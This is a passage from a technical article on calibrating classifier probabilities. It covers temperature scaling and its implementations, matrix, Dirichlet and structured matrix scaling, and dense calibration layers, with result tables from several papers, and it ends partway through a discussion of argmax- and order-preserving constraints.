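With smoothing, 100 examples and ten classes, even a temperature of zero gives the top class 99.1% and each of the others about 0.1%, so the NLL of a mistake is at most 6.9 instead of infinite. The weight on the equal probabilities shrinks as N grows, so smoothing hardly affects large calibration sets. Unlike the limit on β, smoothing allows the fit to raise confidence. It also slightly improved the average log loss in Berta and colleagues' tests on tabular data.

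### Finding the minimum

Any well-tuned optimiser should find the minimum of such a simple function, but the common implementations go about it differently.

Guo and colleagues' original code used L-BFGS, a general method designed for problems with many parameters, which estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. Berta and colleagues note that most implementations apply it to T instead of β. The loss still has a single minimum as a function of T, but it is no longer convex. At high temperatures it levels off towards ln K, the loss of equal probabilities, so the curve becomes concave and its slope approaches zero. Berta and colleagues also found that the choice of step size sometimes led to poor results.

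*Bisection* needs no step size. L is convex, so its slope changes sign only once, and bisection repeatedly halves an interval that contains the change. Berta and colleagues search over ln β between −16 and 16. For the ten cases with a gap of 2, the first step tests ln β = 0, where the slope is 2 × (0.881 − 0.7) = 0.36. Because the slope is positive, the minimum lies below β = 1, and the search discards the upper half of the interval. After 30 such steps the interval is about 0.00000003 wide. Each step takes one calculation on the stored logits. Bisection was faster than four other implementations in Berta and colleagues' comparison on gradient-boosted tree models, and its test loss was equal or lower.

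The scikit-learn library uses Brent's method, which compares values of the loss instead of calculating its slope. The method narrows the interval by fitting parabolas through earlier points and falls back on a slower but dependable search. A copy of the code on GitVerse searches over ln β from −10 to 10 and raises an error if the optimiser reports failure. It doesn't apply the limit β ≤ 1 or smoothing, so on an error-free calibration set β can reach the upper bound of about 22,000.

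For binary classifiers that output one score s, this library creates the logits (−s, s), whose gap is 2s. The probabilities are correct, but the fitted temperature is twice the T in σ(s/T). For the ten cases above, it would be 4.72 instead of 2.36.

The other feature is cross-validation, which can affect accuracy. By default, the library trains several copies of the classifier on different parts of the data, calibrates each one and averages their probabilities. In *Temperature Scaling in Scikit-Learn*, virchan, a developer who helped write the code, describes early tests in which this changed the accuracy, which a single temperature can't do. For a network that is already trained, scikit-learn's user guide, *Probability calibration*, recommends a wrapper called FrozenEstimator.

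### A fault in the original code

Even with one parameter, the implementation can decide whether calibration helps. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, compared three implementations of temperature scaling in 1,365 experiments, which covered seven types of model, 65 tabular datasets with three or more classes, and three test splits. These are the average changes on test data, where a negative number is an improvement:

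| Implementation | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' original code | +0.0278 | +0.0112 |
| torchcal | −0.0116 | −0.0024 |
| probmetrics (bisection with smoothing) | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |

The original code made the probabilities worse on average, while the other two improved them. The 2026 paper attributes the original code's poor results to its optimiser, which did not reliably reach the minimum. Smoothing may explain some of the difference between probmetrics and the others, but torchcal fits a plain temperature and still does much better than the original. The original developers fixed the fault after Berta and colleagues reported it, and the current version performs better than the table shows.

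The fault's effect was measured on tabular models, and five of the seven model types were not neural networks. The effect may have been different for the image classifiers the code was written for. Older papers that used this code as a baseline may have understated what temperature scaling can do, and so overstated the advantage of their own methods.

According to their documentation, Lightning UQ Box and PyHealth also derived their temperature scaling code from the original. A fix to the original doesn't automatically reach these copies, so a fitted temperature is worth checking directly. The NLL on the calibration set should be no higher than at T = 1, and it should equal the average entropy. If either check fails, the optimiser has stopped too early, unless the solution lies at a limit on β.

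### Logits and log-probabilities give the same fit

Some of these implementations take logits and others take probabilities, but the choice doesn't affect the fitted temperature. Log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant that all the classes share. After multiplication by β the classes still share it, so it cancels in the softmax:

softmax(β ln p) = softmax(βz)

This holds for every example and every β. The two versions of L(β) are therefore the same function, with the same minimum.

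Rounding can make the fit fail. In single precision, a class whose logit is more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero, and the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity. If that class is the true one, the loss is infinite at every positive β. scikit-learn avoids this by adding a tiny constant to each probability before taking the logarithm. The probmetrics package instead raises any log-probability below about −90 to that value. Both methods change the largest logit gaps, which can affect the temperature if the network makes extremely confident mistakes.

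### Matching accuracy instead of loss

The NLL is not the only possible target. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the temperature at which the average confidence on the calibration set equals the accuracy:

(1/n) Σᵢ maxₖ pᵢₖ = accuracy

The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. If the assumed model of the data is correct, the ideal Bayesian predictor's average confidence equals its expected accuracy. Clarté and colleagues impose this property on a network that may not have it.

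Average confidence falls steadily from near 1 toward 1/K as the temperature rises, so bisection works here too. (The highest of K probabilities can't be less than 1/K, although Clarté and colleagues give the lower limit as zero.) A solution therefore exists only if the accuracy is between 1/K and 1. If there are no errors, the temperature again goes to zero, so expectation consistency needs the same safeguards as the NLL.

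For the 20 binary cases, it gives a temperature of about 2.06 instead of 1.98. The confidences become 0.725 and 0.875, which average exactly 0.8. Each group's confidence is still off by 0.025, so changing the target moves the error between the groups without removing it.

The two methods also give similar results on real networks. Clarté and colleagues compared them on eight combinations of image dataset and network, including these four:

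| Dataset and network | T from NLL | T from accuracy | ECE before | ECE with NLL | ECE with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 1.59 | 1.55 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 7.9% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 19.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-100, RepVGG-A2 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 5.3% | 4.6% | 4.4% |

Matching accuracy gave a lower ECE in six of the eight cases, by at most half a percentage point, and the same ECE in the other two. ECE somewhat favours this method because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which expectation consistency closes on the calibration set. The Brier scores, which don't have this bias, differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Clarté and colleagues found larger advantages in a theoretical model of logistic regression with many features, where the result depended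 on how the labels were generated.

The last row of the table resembles the two-group example. Both temperatures are close to 1 and neither removes much of the error, probably because the network is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

Either target is reasonable for fitting a single temperature, but minimizing the NLL also works for larger layers. Setting average confidence equal to accuracy gives only one equation, which is enough to determine one parameter but not the separate weights and offsets of a layer that treats the classes differently.

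## Adding class weights, full matrices and dense layers

Larger calibration layers treat the classes differently, so they can correct errors that a single temperature can't. This table shows what each layer passes to the softmax for class k, and how many parameters it has with K classes:

| Layer | Softmax input for class k | Parameters | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | βzₖ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
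| Shared slope with offsets | βzₖ + bₖ | K + 1 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
| Vector scaling | aₖzₖ + bₖ | 2K | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | Σⱼ wₖⱼzⱼ + bₖ | K(K + 1) | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |
| Dirichlet calibration | Σⱼ wₖⱼ ln pⱼ + bₖ | K(K + 1) | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |
| Quadratic layer | Σᵢⱼ qₖᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σⱼ wₖⱼzⱼ + bₖ | K³ + K² + K | 1,110 | 1,010,100 | 1,001,001,000 |
| Three dense layers | output of a small network | 15K² + 23K + 8 | 1,738 | 152,308 | 15,023,008 |

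Vector and matrix scaling come from Guo and colleagues, and Dirichlet calibration from Kull and colleagues. The shared slope with offsets is older, and *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) credits it to Brümmer and van Leeuwen (2006) and calls it "direction-preserving". The last row uses the layer widths that Rahimi and colleagues chose.

Some of these parameters are redundant, because adding the same vector to every row of the matrix W, or the same constant to every offset, shifts all the softmax inputs equally and does not change the probabilities. Matrix scaling therefore has K² − 1 effective parameters, or 99 with ten classes. In every layer except the dense network, the softmax input is linear in the parameters, so the NLL is convex and any local minimum is a global minimum.

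### What class-specific parameters can correct

For the ten predictions in the opening section, the best single temperature, 5.9, lowered the NLL from 1.118 to 0.927. Adding offsets of −3.30, 0 and −0.41, with a shared slope of 2, lowers it further to 0.832, which is the refinement error, so no calibration error remains. The slope squares each probability, and the offsets multiply the results by 1/27, 1 and 2/3. For the prediction (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), this gives 0.0133, 0.04 and 0.0267, which rescale to the actual class frequencies of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The same operation turns (0.9, 0.1, 0) into (3/4, 1/4, 0), which also matches the actual class frequencies.

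A slope of 2 is a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the predictions, whereas the single temperature flattened them. The model's main fault was a bias towards class 1, and without offsets, flattening was the only way to reduce its effect. A perfect fit to so few examples is weak evidence of how the model will perform on new data, but the example shows that a fitted temperature can be misleading when the classes have different biases.

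Vector scaling also gives each class its own slope, so adding the same constant to every logit can change the scaled probabilities, even though it doesn't change the original ones. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) both give class 1 a probability of 0.665. With slopes of 1.1, 1 and 1 and no offsets, scaling changes this to 0.708 for the first set and 0.99998 for the second, because the larger slope also multiplies the constant. Using log-probabilities instead of logits avoids this problem by fixing the constant, with little increase in log loss. Kull and colleagues found that matrix scaling on logits had a lower log loss than Dirichlet calibration, which uses log-probabilities, on 11 of 14 networks, by less than 1% on average.

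In matrix scaling, the score of one class can affect the probability of another. Kull and colleagues fitted Dirichlet calibration to a network that classifies photographed house numbers and found a weight of 0.63 from class 8 to class 2. This weight raised the probability of class 2 when the network gave class 8 a high probability, which removed 26 confusions between the two classes.

Dirichlet calibration is named after the Dirichlet family of distributions over probability vectors. If the backbone's predictions p for inputs of class k follow a Dirichlet distribution, their density is proportional to the product of pⱼ^(αₖⱼ − 1) over all classes j, so its logarithm is a weighted sum of the ln pⱼ plus a constant. Adding the log of the class's frequency, as Bayes' rule requires, gives the formula in the table. The formula can still work when the predictions have some other distribution. Dirichlet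 calibration narrowly passed the test of classwise calibration at the 1% level (p-value 0.016) on the CIFAR-10 network for which a single temperature had failed it.

### Why the exact correction can be quadratic

Even a linear layer can be too simple. In their paper on structured matrix scaling, Berta and colleagues show this for a logistic classifier whose input features are normally distributed within each of two classes. The logit x is a weighted sum of the features, so it's also normally distributed within each class. Let its mean and standard deviation be m₊ and s₊ in the positive class and m₋ and s₋ in the negative class, and let the class frequencies be π₊ and π₋. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of the positive class are

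ln(π₊s₋ / π₋s₊) + (x − m₋)²/(2s₋²) − (x − m₊)²/(2s₊²)

Expanding the squares gives ax² + bx + c, with

- a = 1/(2s₋²) − 1/(2s₊²)
- b = m₊/s₊² − m₋/s₋²
- c = ln(π₊s₋ / π₋s₊) + m₋²/(2s₋²) − m₊²/(2s₊²)

The x² term disappears only if the two standard deviations are equal, in which case Platt scaling is exact. If c is also zero, as in the earlier symmetric case, a single temperature is enough.

Suppose the classes are equally common, with means of 2 and −2, but the positive class has a standard deviation of 2 and the negative class a standard deviation of 1. Then a = 0.375, b = 2.5 and c = 0.807:

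| Logit | Backbone's probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | 33.3% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 6.3% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 99.9% |

The true probability falls and then rises again as the logit decreases, because extreme values in either direction are more likely to come from the class with the wider spread. A slope and offset can't reproduce this, because they give a curve that only rises or only falls. However, fewer than 5% of inputs have a logit below the turning point of about −3.3. A calibration set would contain few examples there, so a fitted quadratic curve would be least reliable where it differs most from a straight line.

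Berta and colleagues tested all three forms on 2,184 binary tabular experiments, which covered seven types of model, 104 datasets and three test splits. These are the average changes on test data:

| Correction | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Slope only (temperature) | −0.0142 | −0.0018 |
| Slope and offset | −0.0154 | −0.0026 |
| Quadratic | −0.0181 | −0.0034 |

The quadratic correction was the only method that ranked significantly better than all the others. Its advantage appeared only with larger calibration sets; on small ones, the three forms performed about equally. The gains were modest. Adding Laplace smoothing to the temperature improved its log loss to −0.0167, almost as large an improvement as replacing the straight line with the quadratic curve.

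The same derivation for K classes gives the quadratic layer in the table above. If every class has the same covariance matrix, the quadratic terms are equal for all classes and cancel in the softmax, so matrix scaling is exact. Berta and colleagues did not test the full quadratic layer because its parameter count grows with the cube of K. Real logits are not normally distributed, although logistic formulas are also exact for many other distributions. The derivation therefore shows that temperature scaling can be too simple, but not which layer a given network needs.

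### How an unrestricted matrix overfits

Guo and colleagues' early results suggested that extra parameters were useless or harmful. The slopes they fitted in vector scaling were nearly equal across classes, so the layer did almost the same as a temperature. They concluded that miscalibration was "intrinsically low dimensional". Matrix scaling gave very different results depending on the number of classes. These are their figures for 110-layer networks, with 5,000 calibration images for each dataset:

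| Dataset | Layer | NLL | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.329 | 6.21% |
| | Temperature | 0.210 | 6.21% |
| | Vector | 0.209 | 6.37% |
| | Matrix | 0.205 | 6.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 1.498 | 27.83% |
| | Temperature | 1.044 | 27.83% |
| | Vector | 1.049 | 27.82% |
| | Matrix | 2.564 | 38.77% |

With ten classes, the matrix has 110 parameters, or one for every 45 calibration images, and it gave the lowest NLL. With 100 classes, it has about two parameters per image. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the fit did not converge.

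A matrix this large can also have no best fit, for the same reason that a fitted temperature goes to zero when the backbone makes no errors. This is much more likely with a matrix, because the matrix can remove errors itself by changing predictions. The weights then grow until the optimiser stops, and mistakes on new images incur an extremely high loss.

Kull and colleagues found that regularisation can stop a layer with tens of thousands of parameters from overfitting a small calibration set, although Guo and colleagues had expected any layer of that size to overfit even with regularisation. Kull and colleagues added two penalties to the NLL, one proportional to the average squared off-diagonal weight and the other to the average squared offset. They left the diagonal weights unpenalised so that each class could keep its own slope. They chose the strength of both penalties by five-fold cross-validation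 on the calibration set.

With these penalties, matrix scaling had the best average rank for log loss on 14 image networks, ahead of Dirichlet calibration, vector scaling and a single temperature. On a 110-layer CIFAR-100 network, it reached a log loss of 1.074, compared with 1.092 for a single temperature and 1.694 without calibration. Dirichlet calibration with an ordinary L2 penalty did worse than a single temperature on the same network, with a log loss of 1.212.

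Kull and colleagues also tested whether the off-diagonal weights affected log loss by setting them to zero after fitting. On six of the 14 networks, log loss changed by less than 0.0001, so the penalty had already reduced the layer to little more than vector scaling. On the other eight, log loss became significantly worse, so interactions between classes mattered. The full matrix also beat vector scaling on those eight networks in a repeat of the comparison on new data splits.

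### Structured matrix scaling

Cross-validation makes fitting slow, because it repeats the fit for every combination of penalties. Berta and colleagues designed *structured matrix scaling* to work without it:

1. Convert the backbone's probabilities to log-probabilities, with a floor of about −90.
2. Fit a temperature, with Laplace smoothing, and rescale the log-probabilities.
3. Fit a matrix W and offsets b to the result, with separate penalties on three groups of parameters.

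The matrix has 1 + vₖ in its diagonal entries and mₖⱼ in the others. With the default settings, the third step minimises

average NLL + (K/n) Σ bₖ² + (K/n) Σ vₖ² + (K(K − 1)/n) Σ mₖⱼ²

where n is the number of calibration examples. If the penalties reduce every b, v and m to zero, W is the identity matrix, and the layer does nothing beyond the temperature. The layer thus falls back on temperature scaling when data are scarce. *Structured vector scaling* is the same method without the off-diagonal weights.

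Multiplying the formula by n shows how strict the penalties are. With 100 classes, changing one diagonal weight by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1² = 1 to the penalty, so the change helps only if it lowers the calibration set's total NLL by more than 1. Changing an off-diagonal weight by the same amount adds 9,900 × 0.1² = 99. With ten classes, the two penalties are 0.1 and 0.9. These penalties don't depend on n, but the possible reduction in total NLL grows with n, so larger calibration sets allow larger corrections.

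The temperature comes first because the effect of a penalty depends on the size of the logits. Adding 1 to a class's score takes a weight change of 0.1 if the logit is 10, but a change of 1 if the logit is 1. The squared penalty is 100 times as large in the second case, even though the correction is the same. Rescaling brings networks with large and small logits to a more similar range, so the same default penalty settings can suit both.

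Berta and colleagues ran an automated search for better settings on 33 datasets. Penalties that became stricter for larger groups of parameters generally did better. Kull and colleagues' averages do the opposite at a fixed strength, because dividing by the number of weights weakens the penalty on each one as K grows. On 32 further datasets, however, the tuned settings performed about as well as setting every constant to 1, so Berta and colleagues kept the simple version.

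### Results on tabular data

The 1,365 multiclass experiments that exposed the fault in the original temperature code also compared the larger layers. These are the average changes in test log loss:

| Layer | Without penalties | Structured version |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −0.0116 | −0.0148 (smoothing only) |
| Vector scaling | −0.0053 | −0.0174 |
| Matrix scaling | +0.0642 | −0.0210 |

Each increase in parameters made the result worse without penalties and better with them. Without penalties, matrix scaling raised the log loss on almost half of the datasets. The structured, penalized versions improved the Brier score by 0.0024, 0.0034 and 0.0046. Structured matrix scaling ranked significantly better than all the other methods across the 65 datasets, and it had the best average rank regardless of the number of classes or calibration examples.

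Dirichlet calibration lowered log loss by 0.0089 on average, less than well-implemented temperature scaling did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dirichlet calibration, because Berta and colleagues fixed its penalties at a default value instead of cross-validating them for each dataset. A single Dirichlet fit already took about 70 times as long as structured matrix scaling, so they skipped the cross-validation. The same group also ran the *CalArena* benchmark, where structured matrix scaling again came first, so an independent comparison would be useful.

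### Results on image networks

For image networks, Berta and colleagues used outputs that Kull and colleagues had published. These are the changes in test log loss for five of them:

| Network and dataset | Temperature | Vector, no penalty | Structured vector | Matrix, no penalty | Structured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | −0.023 | −0.076 | −0.073 | −0.077 | −0.080 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | −0.149 | −0.150 | −0.151 | −0.146 | −0.155 |
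| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | −0.134 | −0.266 | −0.219 | +8.204 | −0.273 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | −0.602 | −0.598 | −0.608 | +35.361 | −0.608 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | −0.035 | +0.007 | −0.037 | not run | not run |

The increase of 35.361 for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 brings the average log loss to about 37. Even if the layer misclassified half of the test images, the average mistake would have a loss of about 74, or a probability of around 10⁻³² for the true class. Guo and colleagues' matrix raised the loss of a similar network by only about 1.1. The difference probably depends on how large the weights grew during each optimisation.

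The structured version avoids this failure, but on the same network it improves on a single temperature by only 0.006. Kull and colleagues' cross-validated matrix did slightly better there, with a reduction of 0.620. Cross-validation also makes a large difference to Dirichlet calibration, which raised the log loss by 0.400 with Berta and colleagues' fixed penalty but lowered it by 0.598 in Kull and colleagues' tuned version. On these networks, then, the structured method's main advantage over earlier penalties is that it needs no search.

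LeNet-5, a small network designed in the 1990s, benefits much more from the larger layers. On CIFAR-10, structured matrix scaling reduced its log loss by 0.080, more than three times as much as a temperature did. Most of this gain comes from the separate slopes and offsets, since vector scaling alone reduced the loss by 0.076. Kull and colleagues' measurements of the same network suggest that its errors differed between classes, so a single temperature could correct little of the error. Temperature scaling reduced its classwise calibration error only from 0.198 to 0.171, while vector scaling reduced it to 0.057.

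A network's architecture doesn't determine how much vector scaling improves on a temperature. Guo and colleagues trained their own LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, and vector scaling improved its NLL by only 0.002 more than a temperature did. Their version was also much better before calibration, with an NLL of 0.469 compared with 0.823. Checking the trained network's classwise calibration is therefore a better guide than its architecture.

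Penalties can also limit useful corrections. For LeNet-5 on CIFAR-100, vector scaling did better without them. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it did better with them. Unpenalised vector scaling slightly raised the loss of DenseNet-161, while the structured version gave a loss 0.002 lower than temperature scaling, almost no benefit from using 2,000 parameters instead of one.

### Dense layers that start as the identity

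Rahimi and colleagues placed a small neural network on top of the logits. They call its layers *g-layers*, after the function g in their theorem about when minimising the NLL gives full calibration. The network has one to five dense layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Each hidden layer has 3K + 2 units, so the number of weights grows with the square of K (they describe the growth as cubic). A three-layer network for ImageNet has 15 million weights, about 600 for each image in a calibration set of 25,000.

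Three measures limit overfitting:

- The new layers start as the identity function, so before training they pass on the backbone's logits unchanged.
- Weight decay shrinks the weights during training. Rahimi and colleagues chose its strength and the learning rate by five-fold cross-validation, then trained on the whole calibration set.
- Training stops early, according to the NLL on the examples in use for training.

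A network needs more than 2K hidden units to start as the identity. A possible reason is that the common ReLU unit outputs max(0, x), which discards negative values, so each logit needs one unit for its positive part and one for its negative part. The next layer then recovers the logit as x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

Training usually took less than a minute. These are some of the resulting values of ECE:

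| Network and dataset | Before | Temperature | Matrix with Kull's penalties | One dense layer | Three dense layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.75% | 1.13% | 1.05% | 1.13% | 1.35% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 18.48% | 2.38% | 2.72% | 2.40% | 1.60% |
| Wide ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 18.78% | 1.47% | 2.82% | 1.28% | 2.20% |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 21.16% | 0.90% | 2.71% | 0.93% | 0.56% |
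| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 6.54% | 2.08% | 5.35% | 2.03% | 1.99% |

Three dense layers sometimes did better than temperature scaling and sometimes worse, and no depth was best in every case. Results were similarly mixed on a measure without bins. One dense layer has the same formula as matrix scaling, but its ECE on ImageNet was 2.03%, compared with 5.35% for matrix scaling with Kull and colleagues' penalties. So the starting point and the stopping rule can matter as much as the form of the layer.

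ECE covers only the top label, so it can miss improvements from a larger layer. On the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet, the penalised matrix had almost twice the ECE of temperature scaling but a slightly better Brier score (0.351 compared with 0.355). Dense layers mostly brought small gains in Brier score over temperature scaling. The largest was 3.7%, from one dense layer on the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, where temperature scaling had left classwise errors in place. On the other ten networks, no depth improved the score by as much as 1%, and five layers made it up to 1.9% worse.

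Accuracy barely changed, differing from the backbone's by −0.2 to +0.4 percentage points across all networks and depths. With the penalised matrix, the change was also small, between −0.1 and +0.7 points, whereas Guo and colleagues lost 11 points with an unpenalised one. Both results came from careful fitting, since nothing in the layer prevents it from changing a prediction.

The identity start was essential. When Rahimi and colleagues used ordinary random weights instead, accuracy began at chance. The layers then learned to classify from the calibration set, but their calibration suffered. Some CIFAR-100 networks with 2K + 2 (202) hidden units ended with about 1% accuracy, roughly chance, which Rahimi and colleagues attribute to a failed identity start. The required minimum is 200 units, so meeting it doesn't guarantee a correct start. Comparing the new layers' outputs with the original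 logits before training would show whether the identity start had failed.

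## Which predictions an order constraint protects

A constraint on the form of a large calibration layer can guarantee that it never changes predictions, whereas penalties and initializing the layer to the identity only make changes less likely. An *argmax-preserving* layer never changes which class scores highest. An *order-preserving* layer keeps the whole ranking of the classes, so if class 3 scored above class 7 before calibration, it still does afterwards, and tied classes stay tied.

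### Keeping the top class and keeping the ranking

Accuracy depends only on the top class, so an argmax-preserving layer leaves it unchanged. An order-preserving layer also leaves *top-k accuracy* unchanged, which is the share of inputs whose true class is among the k highest-scoring classes. If a layer turns the logits (3, 2, 1) into (3, 1, 2), accuracy stays the same, but class 2 drops out of the top two. That would matter if a program showed users a shortlist. Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020) point out in *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* that a layer keeps the top-k predictions for every k if and only if it is order-preserving. With two classes, preserving the top class also preserves the ranking.

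Vector scaling guarantees neither. Take the logits (2.0, 1.8, 0) and the class weights (0.5, 0.7, 1), with no offsets. The layer outputs (1.0, 1.26, 0), so the prediction changes from class 1 to class 2:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.512 | 0.419 | 0.069 |
| Probability after | 0.375 | 0.487 | 0.138 |

The weights are all positive, so across inputs, each class's score still rises with its own logit. The predicted class can change, however, because it depends on how the scores of different classes compare for the same input.

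"Order-preserving" can refer to the order of inputs or to the order of classes for a single input. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues use it for isotonic regression, a binary method that fits a rising step function and so never reverses the order of two inputs. A method that keeps inputs in order can still change predictions. For example, adding 1 to every binary logit preserves the order of inputs but raises a probability of 0.378 to 0.622, which changes the predicted class. When Berta and colleagues required a tree-based calibrator to keep inputs in order, its results improved across 832 binary experiments.

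### Why a linear layer can only be a temperature

Matrix scaling computes Wz + b from the logits z. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if this layer keeps the top class for every possible z, then

W = βI + 1αᵀ and b = γ1, with β > 0

Here I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones, α is any vector and γ is any number. The term 1αᵀ adds the same row, αᵀ, to every row of the matrix, so the output is βz plus a number that is the same for every class. The softmax cancels that number, leaving softmax(βz), which is temperature scaling.

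For example, β = 2 and α = (1, 0, −1) give the matrix with rows (3, 0, −1), (1, 2, −1) and (1, 0, 1). For the logits (2, 1, 0), this matrix gives the same probabilities as a temperature of 0.5, even though it looks like a layer with interactions between classes. The matrix turns the logits into (6, 4, 2) and the temperature turns them into (4, 2, 0), a difference of 2 in every class.

The proof applies the layer to a few simple vectors in which some classes tie for first place. Those classes must also tie in the output.

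1. If all the logits are zero, every class ties, and the output is b. All the offsets are therefore equal, and they can be ignored from here on.
2. Take three classes i, j and k. Set their logits to 1 and the rest to 0. Rows i and k must give equal outputs, so wᵢᵢ + wᵢⱼ + wᵢₖ = wₖᵢ + wₖⱼ + wₖₖ.
3. Set only the logits of i and k to 1. Now wᵢᵢ + wᵢₖ = wₖᵢ + wₖₖ. Subtracting this from the previous equation leaves wᵢⱼ = wₖⱼ, so all the off-diagonal entries in column j are equal. Call their value αⱼ.
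4. Set every logit to 1. All the rows must have the same sum, so wⱼⱼ − αⱼ is the same for every class. Call this number β.
5. Set only the first logit to 1. Class 1 must come first, so β + α₁ > α₁, which means β is positive.

With two classes, steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary, because each column has only one off-diagonal entry.

The theorem doesn't depend on exact ties, which are rare in real logits. A linear layer is continuous, so if it keeps the top class whenever class i or class k is ahead by even a tiny amount, it must also keep an exact tie between them.

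Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) reach the same result in a different way in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*. A matrix maps the set of logit vectors in which class i scores highest into itself only if all its rows have the same sum and row i has the smallest entry in every column except column i. For this to hold for every class, all rows except row j must tie for the smallest entry in column j, so the off-diagonal entries within each column are equal.

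The theorem concerns all possible logit vectors, not just those in a particular dataset. A vector-scaling layer with nearly equal weights may change no predictions on a test set of 10,000 images and still change the prediction for the next image, if its two largest logits are close enough. Unchanged test accuracy does not prove that the layer preserves the argmax. Accuracy can stay the same while many predictions change, if as many become correct as become incorrect.

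Mattei and Loureiro extend their result to Dirichlet calibration, which is linear in the log-probabilities, but there is an exception with two classes. Let p be the probability of class 1, and give class 1 the score ln p and class 2 the score 2 ln(1 − p) + ln 2. The scores are equal at p = 0.5, and class 1 has the higher score exactly when p is above 0.5, so no prediction changes. However, the layer changes p = 0.9 to 0.978 and p = 0.1 to 0.058. Temperature scaling treats the two classes symmetrically, so a temperature that changes 0.9 to 0.978 would change 0.1 to 0.022. The exception is possible because log-probabilities are not a linear function of the logits.

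Any argmax-preserving layer that does more than apply a temperature must therefore be nonlinear in the logits. For instance, it can let the temperature depend on the input, or use a different matrix for each predicted class.

### What can still change

Preserving the order of the logits puts almost no limit on the size of the probabilities. Dividing the logits (2, 1, 0) by 0.1 keeps the ranking but raises the top probability from 0.665 to 0.99995. A badly fitted temperature can therefore make the NLL much worse without changing accuracy.

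Decisions that depend on a threshold can change too. In the opening section, a false alarm was four times as bad as a miss, so the best rule was to act above a probability of 0.8. Suppose a binary model predicts 0.85 for a group of cases, of which only 70% turn out positive. If a miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs 4, acting costs 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 per case on average, while not acting costs 0.7. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give a general formula for this loss. Whenever miscalibration leads to the wrong side of the threshold, it costs

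(cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) × |actual frequency − threshold|

per case, which is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 here. When it doesn't, it costs nothing. A temperature of 2 would lower the 0.85 to 0.704 and so reverse the decision, although the predicted class stays the same.

This reversal is desirable, but it can cause trouble for a threshold already tuned on the uncalibrated probabilities. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, which a temperature of 2 turns into 2 to 1, so the equivalent threshold is 0.667. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold works as well as calibrating the probabilities, provided that the actual frequency never falls as the prediction rises. With three or more classes, no single conversion of the threshold works, because the new probability of a class also depends on how the old probabilities were spread over the others.

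Some bad decisions can't be fixed by any calibration layer. In the earlier example, the backbone can't tell daylight photos from night photos, so the calibrated probability is 70% for all of them, although the actual frequencies are 90% for daylight and 50% for night. With the same costs and threshold, the best rule based on 70% is never to act, at an average cost of 0.70. Acting on only the daylight photos would reduce the average cost to 0.45.

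An order constraint doesn't protect the ranking of different inputs by confidence either. At a temperature of 2, the confidence for an input with probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) becomes 0.464, and the confidence for one with (0.58, 0.41, 0.01) becomes 0.507. This reverses their order, so a system that refers its lowest-confidence cases to a person could refer different ones after scaling.

An order constraint only partly protects average class proportions. It fixes the number of inputs that the model assigns to each class, so a backbone that predicts class A too often continues to do so. Average probabilities can still change, and a higher temperature can even move an average further from one half, as in the earlier example with T = 2.

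The guarantee also fails for an ensemble if each member has its own calibration layer. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and one model gives A a probability of 0.8 while another gives it 0.3. Their average is 0.55, so the ensemble predicts A. If calibration sets the first model's temperature to 2 and leaves the second unchanged, the probabilities become 0.667 and 0.3. The average falls to 0.483, and the ensemble predicts B, although neither model's own prediction has changed.

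Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, observed this with two small vision transformers on 917 images of cervical cells. Temperature scaling left the better model's accuracy at 96.62% but raised the ensemble's from 97.06% to 97.27%, a difference of about two images. The change could also have lowered accuracy. Averaging the members first and fitting one temperature to the result avoids the problem.

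### The constraint also preserves mistakes

Suppose the backbone narrowly prefers class A on a group of similar inputs, but 60% of them belong to class B. An order-preserving layer has to keep A ahead, so the best it can do is approach 50/50, for an NLL of 0.693. A free layer can output 40/60, which lowers the NLL to 0.673 and raises accuracy on the group from 40% to 60%. The price grows quickly as the backbone's preference becomes more wrong:

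| Share of class B | NLL with A ahead | NLL of a free layer | Accuracy with A ahead | Accuracy of a free layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
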